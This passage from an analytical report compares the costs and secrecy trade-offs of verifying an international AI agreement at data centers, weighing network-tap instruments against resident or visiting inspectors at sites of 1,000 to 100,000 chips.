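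It is unclear whether the reduced set would work, because an operator might hide instructions in the timing of messages or in their technical headers. Cankaya estimates that taps could limit such hidden traffic to around 100 bits a second, but nobody has tested this on real data center traffic, and the estimate describes it as the most important unknown.

How much computing a visit stops depends on what the site does. Stopping a few chips can stall a whole training job, but if the chips are answering customers' questions, stopping 22 of them for an hour costs only about $70 in rent. Under an agreement that bans large training runs, most big sites would be serving customers, so the last column is probably more accurate than the one-hour stop in the grid.

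At the largest site, a resident team therefore appears much cheaper than instruments, at $6.0 million a year against $25.8 million. Even if its specialists earned $3 million each, the team would cost $18.5 million. But the 80% chance of success per check is hard to achieve there. An operator that sees inspectors choose a chip could switch it to permitted work within seconds, and the inspectors would find nothing however often they looked. To prevent this, they would need a constant view of the software.

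There may also be too few people to hire. Round-the-clock teams at the 50 largest data centers would require 500 inspectors, half of them specialists. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say its seven-year limit on employment already drives experts away.

### Cost as a share of what the site is worth

At $46,500 per chip, the three sites are worth about $47 million, $465 million and $4.7 billion. The chip price is uncertain. Scher and colleagues give a price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, or about $31,000 each. A quote for a whole server in Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* implies about $61,000 per chip at seven yuan to the dollar, though the publisher warns that one quote is weak evidence of market prices.

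| Yearly cost of catching a training run, as a share of site value (calculated) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Visits or resident team, no computing stopped | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Visits or resident team, one hour stopped each time | 5.0% | 2.2% | 16.5% |

Monitoring is therefore affordable at the two larger sites unless inspectors repeatedly stop the machines. At a 100-megawatt site, twelve years of the full set of instruments, discounted at the Carnegie model's 6%, would cost about $216 million (calculated). In the same model, moderate tariffs on servers would cost the site's owner $172 million, losing typical state tax incentives $338 million, and a doubling of electricity prices $441 million. AI companies would complain about a burden of this size but would probably still build.

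Delay is a bigger financial risk to the owner than the cost of equipment. In the same model, opening three months late costs $178 million, almost as much as twelve years of monitoring. If inspectors have to approve the building before it opens, a staff shortage at the inspectorate could cost the owner more than the monitoring instruments do. Installing the taps during construction would avoid most of the delay.

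### Secrecy as the tighter limit

The cheapest way to monitor a large site is to let inspectors read everything the chips run. But the operator would then be showing its most valuable software to a foreign government's employees, or to people who might later work for a competitor. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that unrestrained verification could expose such information.

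By a rough calculation, even a small risk to secrecy could outweigh the savings from a resident team. At the largest site, the team costs about $20 million a year less than the full set of instruments. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing for a model the size of Grok 4 would cost about $1 billion (calculated from Epoch AI's estimate of its size). If having the team in the building raised the chance of losing such a model by more than 2 percentage points a year, the expected loss would exceed the saving. No one has measured that increase, but a company that guards its models closely could easily believe it is more than 2 points.

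Instruments reduce the problem but do not remove it. In Cankaya's design, the data stay with the operator, and the inspectorate receives only hashes, short codes computed from the data that identify them without revealing them. When inspectors challenge a random sample, the operator enters the matching data into an isolated set of computers at the site, which re-runs the work and reports little more than whether it matched.

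The need to protect the operator's secrets is both a reason to avoid resident inspectors and the main reason that the alternative is expensive. Verification servers make up 61% of the purchase cost at the largest site, and inspectors who could read the operator's code and records would need far fewer of them.

At the small site, the choice between visits and instruments is more likely to depend on cost. Visits cost about 5% of the site's value each year, and an operator with 1,000 chips is less likely to have a model that a government would steal. The operator might accept inspectors who read its code if that were cheaper, but at these prices instruments also cost less.

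### Which regime should come first

Andersson Sundén and colleagues prioritize continuous monitoring and would send inspectors in response to anomalies or a state's request, and routinely to the most important sites. Most of the monitoring they describe would take place outside the building, using power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and any data that companies volunteer. This should cost much less per site than taps, since much of the data already exists. It could show that a site is larger than its owner declared, but it would be unlikely to reveal a seven-hour training run. The results support continuous monitoring for detecting such a run only if the instruments are inside the building.

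Cankaya does want them inside, and wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible, to protect secrets and because a system would have to screen millions of workloads a day. The full set priced above costs 1.6% to 2.3% of the site's value to buy, which is within the 10% limit but above the 1% ideal.

The design still needs people to watch who enters and what they touch, guard the perimeter, and inspect a random sample of the equipment. One guard post staffed at all hours takes five people and costs about $1.1 million a year at the ledger's rates. Adding this post would nearly triple the cost of monitoring the small site with instruments, to $1.7 million, which is still less than the $2.3 million for visits.

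None of this equipment is ready for use in a treaty. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people broadly agreed on a minimum design and were planning small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could immediately visit data centers, count chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. The grid supports this approach for missing chips, where visits are 6 to 19 times cheaper than instruments. The cameras would also solve the problem of seals that technicians break during repairs. But counting chips does not stop a training run on chips that never move. Until better instruments exist, catching such a run requires access to the software, which raises the secrecy problem again.

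At these prices, it makes sense to start with resident inspectors and move to mechanisms in the chips later, as Scher and colleagues propose, but an inspectorate has little financial reason to switch. If checks don't interrupt computing, the full set of instruments takes about 4.6 years to pay for itself at the medium site, longer than its assumed four-year life, and about 44 years at the large site (both calculated). The reduced set, with taps only on the outgoing lines, would pay for itself at the large site within months, so testing whether those taps can be evaded would be worth far more than it cost.
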